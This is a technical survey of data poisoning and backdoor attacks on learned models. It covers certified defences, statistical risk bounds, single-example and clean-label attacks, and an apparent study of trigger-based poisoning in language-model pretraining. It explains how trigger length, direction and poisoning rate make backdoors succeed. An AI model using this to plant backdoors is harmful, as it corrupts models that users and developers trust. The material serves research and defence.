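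Better analysis of each step on its own reduces the width of the intervals by less than half. Most of the improvement comes from analysing the steps together, which accounts for how the parameters at one step depend on those at the step before. Sosnin and colleagues also trained the model with each of the 128 possible label flips. Every limit from the last method matched the result of at least one flip, so none of those intervals could be narrower.

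### From parameters to predictions

To certify a prediction, Abstract Gradient Training checks whether the predicted class keeps the highest score for all parameters within the intervals. This check can be too strict even if each interval is as narrow as possible, because there may be no single attack that pushes all the parameters to their limits at once.

The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in 2026 treats the altered data, the whole training run and the test predictions as a single problem. A solver searches directly for the permitted attack that does the most damage, so no information is lost between training and testing. If the solver finishes, it returns that attack and an exact limit on its effect. If it runs out of time, the best limit found so far is still valid but may overstate the possible damage.

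The two methods work at very different scales.

| | Abstract Gradient Training | Exact mixed-integer method |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Small neural networks, and the final layers of larger ones | A single linear layer |
| Data | Batches of up to 10,000 examples | 80 to 320 training examples in total |
| Attacks | Hundreds of altered examples per batch, or thousands if the changes are small | Up to 5 flipped labels, 8 substituted examples or 50 slightly changed numerical labels |
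| Extra cost | Usually less than twice the time of ordinary training | Up to an hour per problem in the experiments |

In one experiment with Abstract Gradient Training, researchers fine-tuned the last layer of a network to distinguish normal from abnormal eye scans. Each batch had 6,000 scans, half of them from a class in which an attacker might have mislabelled some scans. With up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy was at least as high as the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

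Results for backdoors were much weaker, because the certificate must also cover the trigger at test time. Even with no poisoned training data, guaranteed accuracy fell below 50% when each input value could change by 0.009, whereas a white square used as a trigger can change pixel values by as much as 1.

Abstract Gradient Training works better with large batches because each altered example has less effect on the average gradient. On the small datasets used to test the exact method, Abstract Gradient Training and other earlier methods with looser bounds could not guarantee an accuracy above 0%.

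The exact method soon becomes impractical as the attacker's budget grows. On a set of 100 points in two classes, the solver could identify and prove the worst attack within an hour when up to five labels were flipped, but not six or more. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. Sosnin and colleagues describe how to extend the method to backdoors by also letting the attacker alter test inputs, but their experiments cover only attacks that reduce accuracy or stop training from converging.

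## Changes in error on clean and triggered inputs

A shift in the parameters matters to users only if it changes the model's errors. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* bounds the poisoned model's risk on clean inputs, r_cl, and on triggered inputs, r_bd, for its two-class coin-toss attack. In this attack, the trigger is a fixed vector η and the attacker's label is 0.

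The bounds are simplest when the loss is the absolute difference between the predicted and true probabilities of label 1, which is never more than 1.

### Upper bounds on the two risks

Let r_poi be the poisoned model's risk on fresh examples from μ_poi, the mixture behind its training data. This is ordinary learning error, and for many methods it approaches zero as the dataset grows. With absolute loss, the bounds are

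r_cl ≤ (r_poi + h) / (1 − ρ)

r_bd ≤ (r_poi + h) / ρ

The overlap term h depends on how widely the clean data spread in the trigger's direction. It is the probability that a clean example lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean in that direction, using the class for which this probability is higher.

At ρ = 0.01, the clean bound multiplies the learning error by about 1.01 and the triggered bound multiplies it by 100. If r_poi is 0.005 and h is negligible, the clean risk is at most 0.00505, but the triggered risk could be as high as 0.5, because the learner might make all its errors on the 1% of inputs that carry the trigger. If r_poi is as large as ρ, the triggered bound is at least 1, so it doesn't restrict the triggered risk.

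The overlap term can also make the triggered bound useless. If the clean data follow a bell curve in the trigger's direction and the trigger is 8 standard deviations long, h is 0.046 and the bound is at least 4.6. At 16 standard deviations, h adds only 0.0063 to the bound. The bound is loose at 8 standard deviations, where a perfect learner's risk on triggered inputs is below 0.001 if the two classes are equally common and the trigger is perpendicular to the line between their means.

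The bounds also require the trigger to be at least four times as long as the component of m₁ − m₀ in its direction, where m₀ and m₁ are the class means. Some such condition is necessary because a trigger equal to m₁ − m₀ would move examples of class 0 into the middle of class 1 while keeping the label 0, and no learner could tell them from clean examples of class 1.

### Where the bounds come from

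The average loss over the mixture is (1 − ρ) times the average over clean inputs plus ρ times the average over triggered inputs. Neither term can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. The clean average is therefore at most the total divided by 1 − ρ, and the triggered average is at most the total divided by ρ.

These averages compare the model with the true probabilities in the mixture, which aren't quite the right answers for clean or triggered inputs. Let w(x) be the probability that an example from the mixture with input x is poisoned. Every poisoned example has the label 0, so

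P_poi(1 | x) = (1 − w(x)) × P_cl(1 | x)

Even a perfect learner of the mixture therefore underestimates the probability of label 1 on clean inputs by w(x) P_cl(1 | x). On triggered inputs the correct probability of label 1 is 0, so any probability the learner gives that label is error. Both errors are large only where clean and triggered examples overlap, and h limits this overlap. The learner's average error on triggered inputs is exactly (1 − ρ)/ρ times its average error on clean inputs, or 99 times at ρ = 0.01.

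### How long the trigger must be

The paper also proves lower bounds. With absolute loss they are

r_cl ≥ C₁ρg − C₂r_poi

r_bd ≥ C₁(1 − ρ)g − C₂r_poi

where C₁ and C₂ are positive and don't depend on the trigger or on n, the number of training examples. The quantity g is the lowest density of clean class-1 examples near the point m₁ − η. The trigger moves examples from there to the centre of class 1 and labels them 0, which creates a conflict with the clean examples.

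If the trigger stays fixed and g is positive, more data can't remove this conflict. The clean model's risk keeps falling while the poisoned model's risks level off, so the attack eventually no longer meets the paper's definition of success.

For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, the length of a successful trigger must grow in proportion to √(ln n), so going from 10,000 examples to a million requires a trigger only 22% longer. With squared loss and a clean risk that falls as 1/√n, the proof guarantees that a trigger about 12 standard deviations long succeeds at 10,000 examples.

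The best trigger direction is the one in which the clean data vary least. Flynn and colleagues prove the same result for linear models with squared loss, and their ResNet-18 experiments on CIFAR-10 are consistent with it. Seddik and Seddik's formula for the required trigger strength also implies that low-variance directions are better, although they describe the opposite in their text.

If the clean data have no variation in some direction, h is zero for a trigger of any length in that direction, so any non-zero trigger there succeeds under the definition.

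### Assumptions and deep networks

| Assumption | Purpose | Fit with deep networks on images |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger adds the same η to every input | Makes the triggered inputs a shifted copy of the clean ones | Poor for patches on varied photographs, and for triggers that warp or blend images |
| Each class's density falls in every direction away from its mean | Lets h and g control the overlap | Doubtful for classes with several clusters, but it needs to hold only far from the mean |
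| The loss is Hölder continuous, so a small change in probability changes it only slightly | Turns errors in probability into risk | Holds for squared loss but not for the error rate, which jumps when a probability crosses ½ |
| ρ stays fixed as n grows | Keeps the factor 1/ρ constant | Fails if the number of poisoned examples stays constant while the dataset grows |
| Risk falls equally fast on clean and poisoned data | Lets the poisoned model keep up with the clean one | Doubtful, especially for faint triggers |

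The paper justifies the last assumption by arguing that the clean and poisoned problems usually belong to the same class of functions, such as functions with limited steepness. But with a trigger of length s, the right answer may change from nearly 1 to 0 over a distance of s, which requires a steepness of about 1/s. A very faint trigger may therefore require a very large dataset before the theorem becomes relevant.

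The rates mean little for raw images. The paper's example rate is n^(−2/(p+2)), where p is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this rate is still 0.993 at 50,000 examples. The theory may fit better when the inputs are features from a trained network, which the paper allows. However, a fixed change to the pixels then usually shifts the features of different images by different amounts.

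### A simulation in two dimensions

The paper first tests the theory on two Gaussian classes with means at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), both with a variance of 3 horizontally and ½ vertically. Each run uses 100 training examples with ρ = 0.2, and the learner is kernel smoothing, which averages the labels of nearby examples. The trigger has a length of 1, 3 or 5 and an angle of 0, 45, 90, 135 or 180 degrees to m₁ − m₀. The researchers repeated each experiment 20 times and measured error rates on 1,000 test inputs.

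Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs. The triggered error depended strongly on the trigger's angle and was lowest at 90 degrees, while the clean error changed little with angle. This agrees with the theory, but the vertical direction (90 degrees) both has the least variance and is perpendicular to the line between the classes, so the experiment can't show which property matters. The upper bounds don't apply to the runs at 0 and 45 degrees, where they would require triggers at least 24 and 17 units long, respectively.

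At 180 degrees, the trigger points from class 1 towards class 0, so it would partly work even without poison. With a trigger of length 5, the best clean classifier would label about 94% of triggered inputs as class 0. The paper plots the clean model's error on clean inputs but not its response to the trigger.

### Brightness and poisoning rate in images

The researchers then trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The trigger was a square in the lower-right corner, 2×2 pixels for MNIST and 3×3 for CIFAR-10. They varied its pixel value on a scale from 0 to 255.

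| Pixel value | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, attack success | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 89% | 91% | 81% | 62% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% | 87% | 80% |
| 15 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| 30 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 99% |

Brighter triggers mostly improved both measures, as the theory predicts. Flynn and colleagues found that a stronger training trigger can weaken an attack, but they kept the test trigger fixed. Here the test trigger is as bright as the training trigger, so the two results don't conflict.

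The first row for MNIST shows the limits of the result for directions without variation. The corner is always dark, so any non-zero trigger should succeed with enough data, but with this amount a pixel value of 1 worked only 72% of the time. The poison also can't fully explain the low clean accuracy. A learner that minimized errors on the mixture would lose at most 2ρ, or 10 percentage points, of clean accuracy, but clean accuracy was 17 points lower at a pixel value of 1 than at 30. Imperfect training or variation between runs must account for the rest. The paper gives no clean run for comparison.

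A second MNIST experiment fixed the pixel value at 5 and varied the poisoning rate.

| Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 41% |
| 1% | 98% | 92% |
| 10% | 98% | 99% |
| 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 90% | 94% | 100% |
| 99% | 42% | 100% |

The upper bounds are symmetrical for clean and triggered inputs. At a poisoning rate of 1% they multiply the learning error on triggered inputs by 100, and at 99% they do the same for clean inputs. The experimental results were not symmetrical. When 1% of the data had the trigger, the network gave the attacker's label to 92% of triggered images, but when 1% was clean, it classified only 42% of clean images correctly. Learning to give one answer whenever a square is present takes far less data than learning to recognise ten digits.

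The paper also compared BadNets with three newer attacks on CIFAR-10. The newer attacks changed low-variance dimensions more, relative to the normal variation in those dimensions. But the attacks differ in many other ways, so better evidence about direction comes from Flynn and colleagues' experiment, which changed the direction while keeping the trigger's strength fixed.

The result for directions without variation also holds for generative models. In one test, a translation model trained to output a chosen word whenever the input contained "Brunson" did so more than 96% of the time, and a standard measure of translation quality fell by only 0.3%.

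### When the poisoning rate approaches zero

The theorems do not establish whether an attack can succeed when ρ shrinks as the dataset grows. The paper conjectures that the answer depends on the data and the learner. Its example is nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an input by a vote among the k closest training examples. With 100 poisoned examples and k = 201, the poisoned examples cannot form a majority on their own, however distinctive the trigger is.

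Seddik and Seddik analyze a simplified model with two Gaussian classes, in which the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class. As π falls, keeping the attack's success rate constant requires the trigger strength α to grow as π^(−1/2) for a linear classifier, but only as π^(−1/4) for a model that can also learn a quadratic feature. If π falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times as strong for the linear classifier and about 3.2 times as strong for the other model.

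The linear classifier's weight in the trigger's direction is roughly proportional to πα when the effect is small. Applying the trigger multiplies this by α, so the effect on the output is proportional to πα². The quadratic feature's weight is proportional to πα², and the trigger changes the feature in proportion to α², so its effect on the output is proportional to πα⁴. On simulated data with the means and covariance of MNIST threes and eights, a trigger of strength 1 at π = 0.01 succeeded 97% of the time with the quadratic feature and 15% without it. The theory assumes that the model has a feature that already points in the trigger's direction. When Seddik and Seddik trained the feature as well, its overlap with the trigger was 60% to 95% of the maximum.

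### One poisoned example

When one of n examples is poisoned, the factor 1/ρ in the triggered bound equals n. Peinemann and colleagues point out that this quickly makes the bound impractical, so they instead prove directly that the trigger works.

Their linear classifier has labels −1 and +1 and weights w. The learner minimises

½‖w‖² + C × the sum of max(0, 1 − y w·x) over all training examples

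The attacker doesn't need to see any clean examples but must know the learning algorithm, n, the penalty setting C, the maximum length R of a clean input and a bound B on the size of the model's scores. The attacker places one example x_p in a random direction, at distance r from the origin, and labels it +1. In many dimensions, this direction is nearly perpendicular to every clean example. Let τ be a bound such that, with high probability, the cosines of the angles between this direction and the clean examples all lie between −τ and τ.

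At the minimum, w is C times the sum of yx over the examples whose scores fall short of 1 on the correct side. Suppose the poisoned example were one of them. It would contribute Cr² to its own score, and the n clean examples could subtract at most CnτRr. The score would therefore be at least C(r² − nτRr), which is at least 1 if

r ≥ ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

This contradicts the assumption that the score was below 1, so the poisoned example must score at least 1. At test time, the attacker adds B × x_p to an input. The original input's score is at least −B and the trigger adds at least B, so the total is never negative and the model always outputs +1.

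For 1,000 images of 28×28 pixels and a 99% chance of success, τ is about 0.16, and the guarantee requires the poisoned example to be over 150 times as long as the longest clean image. If the clean data have no component in the chosen direction, τ is zero and a length above 1/√C is enough.

The theorem for ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero in each hidden layer, has more conditions. The layers must be very wide and have no constant terms. The weights must stay close to their random starting values under an idealised, continuous form of gradient descent. There must also be a limit on how steeply the network's output changes near x_p. Under these conditions, training eventually gives x_p a positive score. Because the network has no constant terms, multiplying an input by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the output, so x + αx_p gets the same label as x_p + x/α. When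 α is large, x_p + x/α is close to x_p, and the limit on steepness means its score is positive too.

In experiments on five classification datasets, one poisoned example made the trigger work on every test input, and clean accuracy fell modestly in some cases. The poisoned examples could be much shorter than the theorems require. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was at most as long as the longest clean image, but the trigger was about four times as long, so triggered inputs may not be valid images. Peinemann and colleagues don't study whether a defender would notice the attack.

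For clean inputs, they adapt the earlier upper bound to get

r_cl ≤ r_poi / (1 − 1/n)

With 10,000 examples, the factor is 1.0001. The bound has no overlap term because all the poison is at a single point where clean inputs have zero probability of falling. But it still contains r_poi, the risk of a model trained with the poison, so it doesn't show that this risk stays as low as it would have been without the attack. The bound also assumes independent draws from a mixture with ρ = 1/n, so some of the datasets contain no poison.

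### Clean-label attacks

The bounds so far assume that the attacker can change labels. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, study an attacker who adds triggers to a fraction α of the target class and keeps the labels. For any network of fixed width and depth, with high probability,

clean error ≤ (4 − 2α)/(1 − α) × error on the poisoned training set + a term of order 1/√N

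where N is the number of training examples. If the attacker alters 100 of the 1,000 images in class 0, α is 10% and the factor is 4.2. The factor would be 4 even without poison, so most of it comes from the method of proof, which finds a subset of the poisoned data that behaves like independent clean draws. A network that fits its training set perfectly makes the first term zero for any α below 1.

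The remaining term is too large to be useful for ordinary networks. With ten classes, 50,000 images and a network of width 100 and depth 5, its main part is about 8 before it is multiplied by an unspecified constant, while an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the main part to 0.1 would take about 300 million images.

Triggered inputs are harder to bound because the training set contains no triggered images from other classes. A network could fit all the training data and still ignore the trigger on those images. Yu and colleagues therefore add three conditions:

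- The trigger makes a clean network unlikely to recognise images of the target class.
- Triggers for images of the target class resemble those for other images.
- The difference between the poisoned and clean networks' scores for the target class is nearly the same for the trigger alone as for an image with the trigger.

The resulting bound contains the training loss divided by α, because only that share of the target class shows the network the trigger.

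Yu and colleagues designed an attack to meet these conditions approximately. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, they altered 1% of the training images by at most 16/255 per pixel. The attack succeeded 93% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 93% to 91%. Clean accuracy was 93% when they altered 2% of the images, so the fall at 1% may have been random.

### What average accuracy can hide

Yu and colleagues also report accuracy on the target class separately, because a clean-label attack alters only images of that class. In the same experiment, target-class accuracy fell from 94% to 93% with 1% poison and to 92% with 2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they altered 0.8% of the training images, or 400 of the 500 images in the target class. Even if the network misclassified every test image of that class, overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point.

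Lower accuracy on one class can also be offset in the average by higher accuracy on another. In Seddik and Seddik's model, to first order, poisoning makes clean examples of the source class harder to classify and those of the target class easier by the same amount. Average accuracy therefore changes only in proportion to π². Suppose a clean linear classifier is right 93.3% of the time, the attacker poisons 2% of the source class, and the trigger is two standard deviations long. Accuracy falls to 92.7% on the source class and rises to 93.8% on the target class, but the average falls by less than 0.1 points. The attack barely works at this strength. It only raises the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label from 6.7% to 9.5%.

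Smaller groups are even harder to protect. If 0.8% of clean images are barred sevens, a model that gets all of them wrong loses at most 0.8 points of accuracy, and two clean runs can differ by that much. The argument behind the upper bounds also applies to barred sevens, since they are one component of the clean distribution. Their risk is at most the clean risk divided by 0.008, so at ρ = 0.01 the factor on the learning error is about 126 instead of 1.01.

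Measuring accuracy on the group directly requires knowing which group to check and having enough examples of it. A test set of 2,000 ordinary images would contain about 16 barred sevens, so each mistake would change their measured accuracy by about 6 points. If the true accuracy is 90%, estimating it with a standard error of 2 points requires about 225 barred sevens, which would take about 28,000 ordinary test images to obtain.

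## Loss of clean quality in language-model pretraining

Researchers generally judge the pretraining of a language model by the average loss on held-out clean text, often converted to perplexity. They seldom use an error rate because a text usually has several reasonable continuations. In September 2026, Halder and colleagues used perplexity to study how quickly clean quality declines as the poisoning rate rises. Their results don't follow the quadratic law they prove for smooth problems.

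### The relative increase in perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token in a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and its perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A model that always divided its probability equally among 20 tokens, one of them correct, would have a loss of 3.00 and a perplexity of 20.

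Let P_cl and L_cl be the clean model's perplexity and loss on clean text, and P_poi and L_poi the poisoned model's. The relative increase in perplexity is

Δ = P_poi/P_cl − 1 = e^(L_poi − L_cl) − 1

Δ is close to the difference in loss when that difference is small, because e^x − 1 is close to x for small x. If the losses are 3.00 and 3.02, the perplexities are 20.09 and 20.49, and Δ is 2.02%. The approximation gets worse as the difference grows, and a loss increase of 0.5 gives a Δ of 65%.

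Small values of Δ are hard to measure. If final losses vary between seeds as much as in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the difference between one clean run and one independent poisoned run has a standard deviation of about 0.012, so a Δ of 2% could easily be due to chance.

### Gibberish and French

Halder and colleagues trained models with 135, 388, 490, 774 and 1,287 million parameters on web text, in the style of OLMo, an open family of language models. Each poisoned document was a short exchange in which the user's message was a rare Unicode punctuation mark repeated ten times. In the "gibberish" version, the assistant replied with random text made from 256 bytes. In the "language switching" version, it replied with a French translation of the beginning of an English document.

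The repeated mark is a fixed trigger, so the models may well have learned a backdoor. But Halder and colleagues fitted their scaling law only to losses on clean text, which almost never contains the trigger. Δ therefore measures general damage and doesn't show whether a backdoor exists. It may not even be measurable at the poisoning rates a backdoor needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the required number of poisoned documents hardly grows with the dataset, so the required poisoning rate falls as the dataset gets larger.

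The poisoned dataset kept all the clean documents, with the poisoned ones inserted between them. Each poisoned run had a matching clean run with the same architecture, schedule and total number of tokens. Because the total is fixed, a run at a poisoning rate of 10% trains on 10% less clean text, so Δ combines the harm from the poison with the harm from the missing text.

*Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) tests two ways of adding incorrect data to pretraining. One experiment lengthened training as the amount of incorrect data grew, so every model saw the clean data equally often. The other kept the number of steps fixed, so incorrect data displaced clean data. Loss on clean text rose only modestly in both.

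The same poisoning rate can also leave different amounts of clean text intact, depending on where the noise is added. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) models its training data as a mixture of clean text and 5% random noise, as in Huber's contamination model. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) puts random tokens inside clean documents, between the existing tokens or in place of them. If random tokens replace 5% of a document's tokens, about 36% of its 20-token passages remain intact. Adding separate poisoned documents, as Halder and colleagues did, leaves every clean document whole.

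### Why a fractional exponent is surprising

In the experiments by Halder and colleagues, Δ increased with the poisoning rate for both kinds of poison, and a power law fitted it well:

Δ ≈ Cρ^a

The fitted exponent a wasn't a whole number. Predictions of the damage at low poisoning rates from experiments at high ones depend heavily on its value. The table assumes that Δ is 10% at a poisoning rate of 10%.

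| Exponent a | Δ at a rate of 1% | Δ at a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 0.32% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.67 | 2.2% | 0.46% |

The quadratic law derived earlier gives an exponent of 2. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent cannot be fractional when that law's assumptions hold, one of which is that the objective is analytic.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) uses a different smooth formula, which fits the loss as a function of model size, the amount of data and the share of it that is high quality. When this share falls slightly below 100%, the loss in such a formula generally rises in proportion to the share of bad data, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The models tolerated moderate corruption well, possibly because the corrupted samples still contained useful text.

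The sum of a linear and a quadratic term can also look like a power law with a fractional exponent. Suppose the loss increase is 0.1ρ + 10ρ². It is 0.00011 when ρ is 0.1%, 0.002 at 1% and 0.11 at 10%. A power law through the first two points has an exponent of 1.26, and one through the last two has an exponent of 1.74. The missing clean text and stopping before the optimum can each produce a linear term, so a good power-law fit over a limited range of rates doesn't prove that the underlying problem is non-smooth.

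### A threshold that adapts to the poison

Halder and colleagues propose that the fractional exponent comes from heavy-tailed data, in which a few rare examples are extremely large. A learner can keep these examples from dominating the result by truncating the data, reducing any value above a threshold K to K. Lowering K limits the influence of poisoned examples but distorts the clean data more.

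Suppose truncation causes an error of K^(−β) on clean data and the poison adds an error of ρK^γ, where β and γ are positive. The two are equal when

K = ρ^(−1/(β+γ))

and each is then ρ^(β/(β+γ)). Near the clean optimum, the extra risk is proportional to the square of the total error, so its exponent is

a = 2β/(β + γ)

With β = γ = 1, the threshold is 10 at a poisoning rate of 1%. Each error is then 0.1, and the square of their sum is 0.04. At a rate of 0.01%, the threshold is 100, each error is 0.01, and the square of their sum is 0.0004. The poisoning rate and the extra risk both fall by a factor of 100, so the exponent is 1.

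The quadratic law doesn't cover this learner because the threshold, K = 1/√ρ, changes with the poisoning rate ρ. K grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, so the objective isn't analytic at ρ = 0.

### Two exponents from one model

To test the idea, Halder and colleagues analyse a regression problem that they can solve exactly. The model has P coefficients to learn from D examples. Each example provides information about one randomly chosen coefficient, and its strength U follows a heavy-tailed distribution:

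Pr(U > t) = t^(−q) for t ≥ 1

The examples are more extreme when q is smaller. Each poisoned example's label is wrong by an amount proportional to K but small enough that the example is not truncated, so the attacker has to know the threshold.

The result depends on how much data there is for each coefficient. Suppose there are 1,000 coefficients, all examples have equal weight, and 1% of the examples are poisoned with labels that are wrong by 10. With 2,000 examples, 20 are poisoned, and they affect about 2% of the coefficients. A coefficient with two clean examples and one poisoned one shifts by 10/3, so its squared error is about 11, and the average over all coefficients is about 0.22. Cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth affects a tenth as many coefficients, so the average falls to 0.022.

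With a million examples, each coefficient has about 990 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. Every coefficient shifts by 0.1, giving a squared error of 0.01. Cutting the poisoning rate by a factor of ten now reduces every shift to 0.01 and the squared error to 0.0001.

At a fixed threshold, the damage is therefore proportional to ρ when data are scarce and to ρ² when data are plentiful. Choosing the best threshold for each poisoning rate lowers both exponents:

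- **Scarce data.** The ratio P/D stays fixed while ρ approaches zero. The extra risk is of the order of K^(−q) + ρK², and its minimum is proportional to ρ^(q/(q+2)).
- **Plentiful data.** P/D approaches zero first, and then ρ does. The extra risk is of the order of (K^(−(q−1)) + ρK)², and its minimum is proportional to ρ^(2−2/q).

| q | Exponent with scarce data, q/(q+2) | Exponent with plentiful data, 2−2/q |
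|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 1.80 |

At q = 4, cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth reduces the damage to 22% of its former value when data is scarce and to 3% when data is plentiful. As q grows, extreme examples become rarer and the exponent for plentiful data approaches 2, which restores the quadratic law. The exponent for scarce data approaches only 1, because a single poisoned example can distort a coefficient that has few clean examples, even without heavy tails.

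In this model, Halder and colleagues compare the poisoned learner with a clean learner that doesn't truncate, so the damage includes the harm from truncation. In the pretraining experiments, they instead compare two runs that stop after the same number of steps.

### From regression to language models

Ordinary pretraining has no threshold K that adjusts to the poison, but Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time has a similar effect. The more sharply the loss curves in a direction, the faster the model learns it. In their approximation, the unlearned fraction in a direction with curvature λ is e^(−λT), where T is the training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. At T = 10, a direction with curvature 1 is almost completely learned, while one with curvature 0.01 is still about 90% unlearned.

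Longer training reduces the remaining clean error but lets the poison act on more of the flat directions. If there are enough very flat directions, the remaining clean error scales as T^(−β) and the poison's effect as T^γ, where the training time T serves as the threshold.

The support for each part of the argument differs.

| Part of the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| The quadratic law for analytic objectives | Proof |
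| The two exponents in the regression model | Proof, with simulations that agree for q from 1.5 to 4 |
| A power law for Δ in pretraining | A fit to experiments |
| Many very flat directions in a language model | A measurement on one model |
| Truncation by training time as the cause of the fitted exponents | A modelling hypothesis |

The measurement in the fourth row used a separate model with 168 million parameters. Halder and colleagues estimate that the share of directions with curvature below x is proportional to x^0.30 when x is small. Making x a thousand times smaller would then reduce the share only to about an eighth of its previous value, so many directions would be nearly flat.

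The value of 0.30 is uncertain. Two versions of the estimate, which should agree if the power law holds, were still 0.28 and 0.32 at about 3 × 10^−8 of the largest curvature. They nearly agreed at 1.9 × 10^−8, but the estimated numerical error there was already above the paper's tolerance.

Halder and colleagues choose "neutral" values for the other quantities, which nobody has measured. With those values, 0.30 implies β = 0.65, γ = 0.5 and an exponent a of about 1.13. The argument also assumes that the optimiser's scaling of each parameter stays fixed late in training and that the experiments ran for about as long as the linear and quadratic effects of the poison take to become equal.

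### How the exponent drifts

The fitted exponent started near 1 in both the smaller and larger models. As training continued, it fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose to a fractional value above 1 in the larger ones.

The proposed theory explains the second pattern better than the first. For two runs compared at the same step, it gives

increase in loss ≈ Aρ + Bρ²

where A and B depend on the training time. In the larger models, according to the theory, A shrinks and B grows, so the exponent should rise from 1 towards 2.

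But if A and B are positive, the exponent at a single step can't be below 1. The theory gets an exponent of 0 for small models by comparing each poisoning rate at a different training time. With γ = 0.5, a model with a tenth of the poison would have to train 100 times as long. Fits to models saved at the same step don't compare rates this way, so an exponent below 1 needs another explanation. Scarce data could explain it, since it gives exponents below 1 in the regression model.

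The exponent of 1.13 for larger models also describes runs of different lengths, with about 7.4 times as much training for a tenth of the poison. For models saved at the same step, the exponent is 1.5 where the linear and quadratic terms are equal, whatever β and γ are. A fit at one checkpoint therefore doesn't estimate 2β/(β + γ) directly, even if the theory's assumptions all hold.

Applying an exponent fitted at an early checkpoint to the finished model could give a Δ that is wrong by a large factor. Suppose the finished model has a Δ of 10% at a poisoning rate of 10%, and its true exponent is 1.5. An early exponent of 1 would predict a Δ of 0.1% at a rate of 0.1%, ten times the correct value of 0.01%. The constant C also drifts, so the Δ at 10% must be measured on the finished model too.

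Models of different sizes are also hard to compare, because the larger ones trained on more text and with lower learning rates. The 135-million-parameter model trained on 8.7 billion tokens and the largest on 39.9 billion, about twice what the paper's training-budget formula gives. Differences in the exponent could come from size, training length or both.

Other parts of the training recipe also affect clean loss. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026), a first stage of training on 65 million tokens of synthetic data lowered the final loss of a billion-parameter model by 0.10 to 0.15 at every noise level tested. That is a 10% to 14% reduction in perplexity, larger than many poisoning effects a researcher might want to detect.

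Halder and colleagues warn that their power law may fail at very low poisoning rates, where the data for some directions become scarce relative to the poison. They expect it to hold only when ρ is at least about as large as the ratio of effective parameters to effective training examples. They found the law more stable in larger models and suggest that this ratio is lower there. But the raw ratio of parameters to tokens rises from 1.6% in the smallest model to 3.2% in the largest. The effective ratio could behave differently, but no one has measured it, so the lowest rate at which the law applies is unknown.

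## The effect of each additional poisoned example

Clean loss measures the general damage poison does at a given rate, but not how quickly the model learns the backdoor. To measure that, a researcher can record how the model's response to the trigger changes as the number of poisoned examples in the training set rises. Khaddaj and colleagues define this response for any feature of the data, so they can compare a trigger with natural features such as hats.

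### Feature output and strength

A feature here is a yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether an image has a white square in the corner. Its support is the set of training examples that have it. To measure a feature's effect, Khaddaj and colleagues train models on random subsets S′ of the training set and test them on examples z that have the feature but aren't in the subset. The feature output function is

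g(k) = the average of f(z; S′) over all such z and all subsets S′ with exactly k examples of the feature

Here f(z; S′) is the margin, the model's score for z's label minus its highest score for any other label. A poisoned example has the attacker's label, so a positive margin means that the trigger worked. The feature strength is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose eight training images have the white square. A test image can't be in its own training subset, so k runs from 0 to 7. The margins in this table are invented.

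| k | g(k) | s(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 4.0 | – |

The third poisoned image raises the margin by 3.0 and makes the trigger work, while the seventh leaves the margin unchanged. The seven changes in margin add up to 8.0, so at least one of them must be 8/7 or more.

Khaddaj and colleagues measured such a curve on CIFAR-10. They put a red square on 500 of the 50,000 training images, relabeled them as class 0, and trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The margin on triggered images rose steadily with k, while the margin on clean images stayed flat. But almost every random half contains between 217 and 283 of the 500 poisoned images, so the experiment covers only a small part of the curve.

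The effect of an additional poisoned example can also be negative. For a linear model with squared loss, Flynn and colleagues find that a higher poisoning rate increases the model's weight on a weak trigger but can decrease its weight on a strong one.

### Datamodels

Measuring g(k) directly requires knowing which images have the trigger, which is what a defender wants to find out. Khaddaj and colleagues get around this with datamodels. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, define a datamodel as a function that predicts a trained model's output on one fixed input from a list of which training examples were present. The linear version gives every training example a weight:

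predicted margin on z = a constant + the sum of the weights of the examples in the subset

To find the weights for an example z, the researcher trains many models on random subsets, records each model's margin on z and fits a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The regression uses no information about what the training examples look like. The same trained models can be used for every z, but each z needs its own regression.

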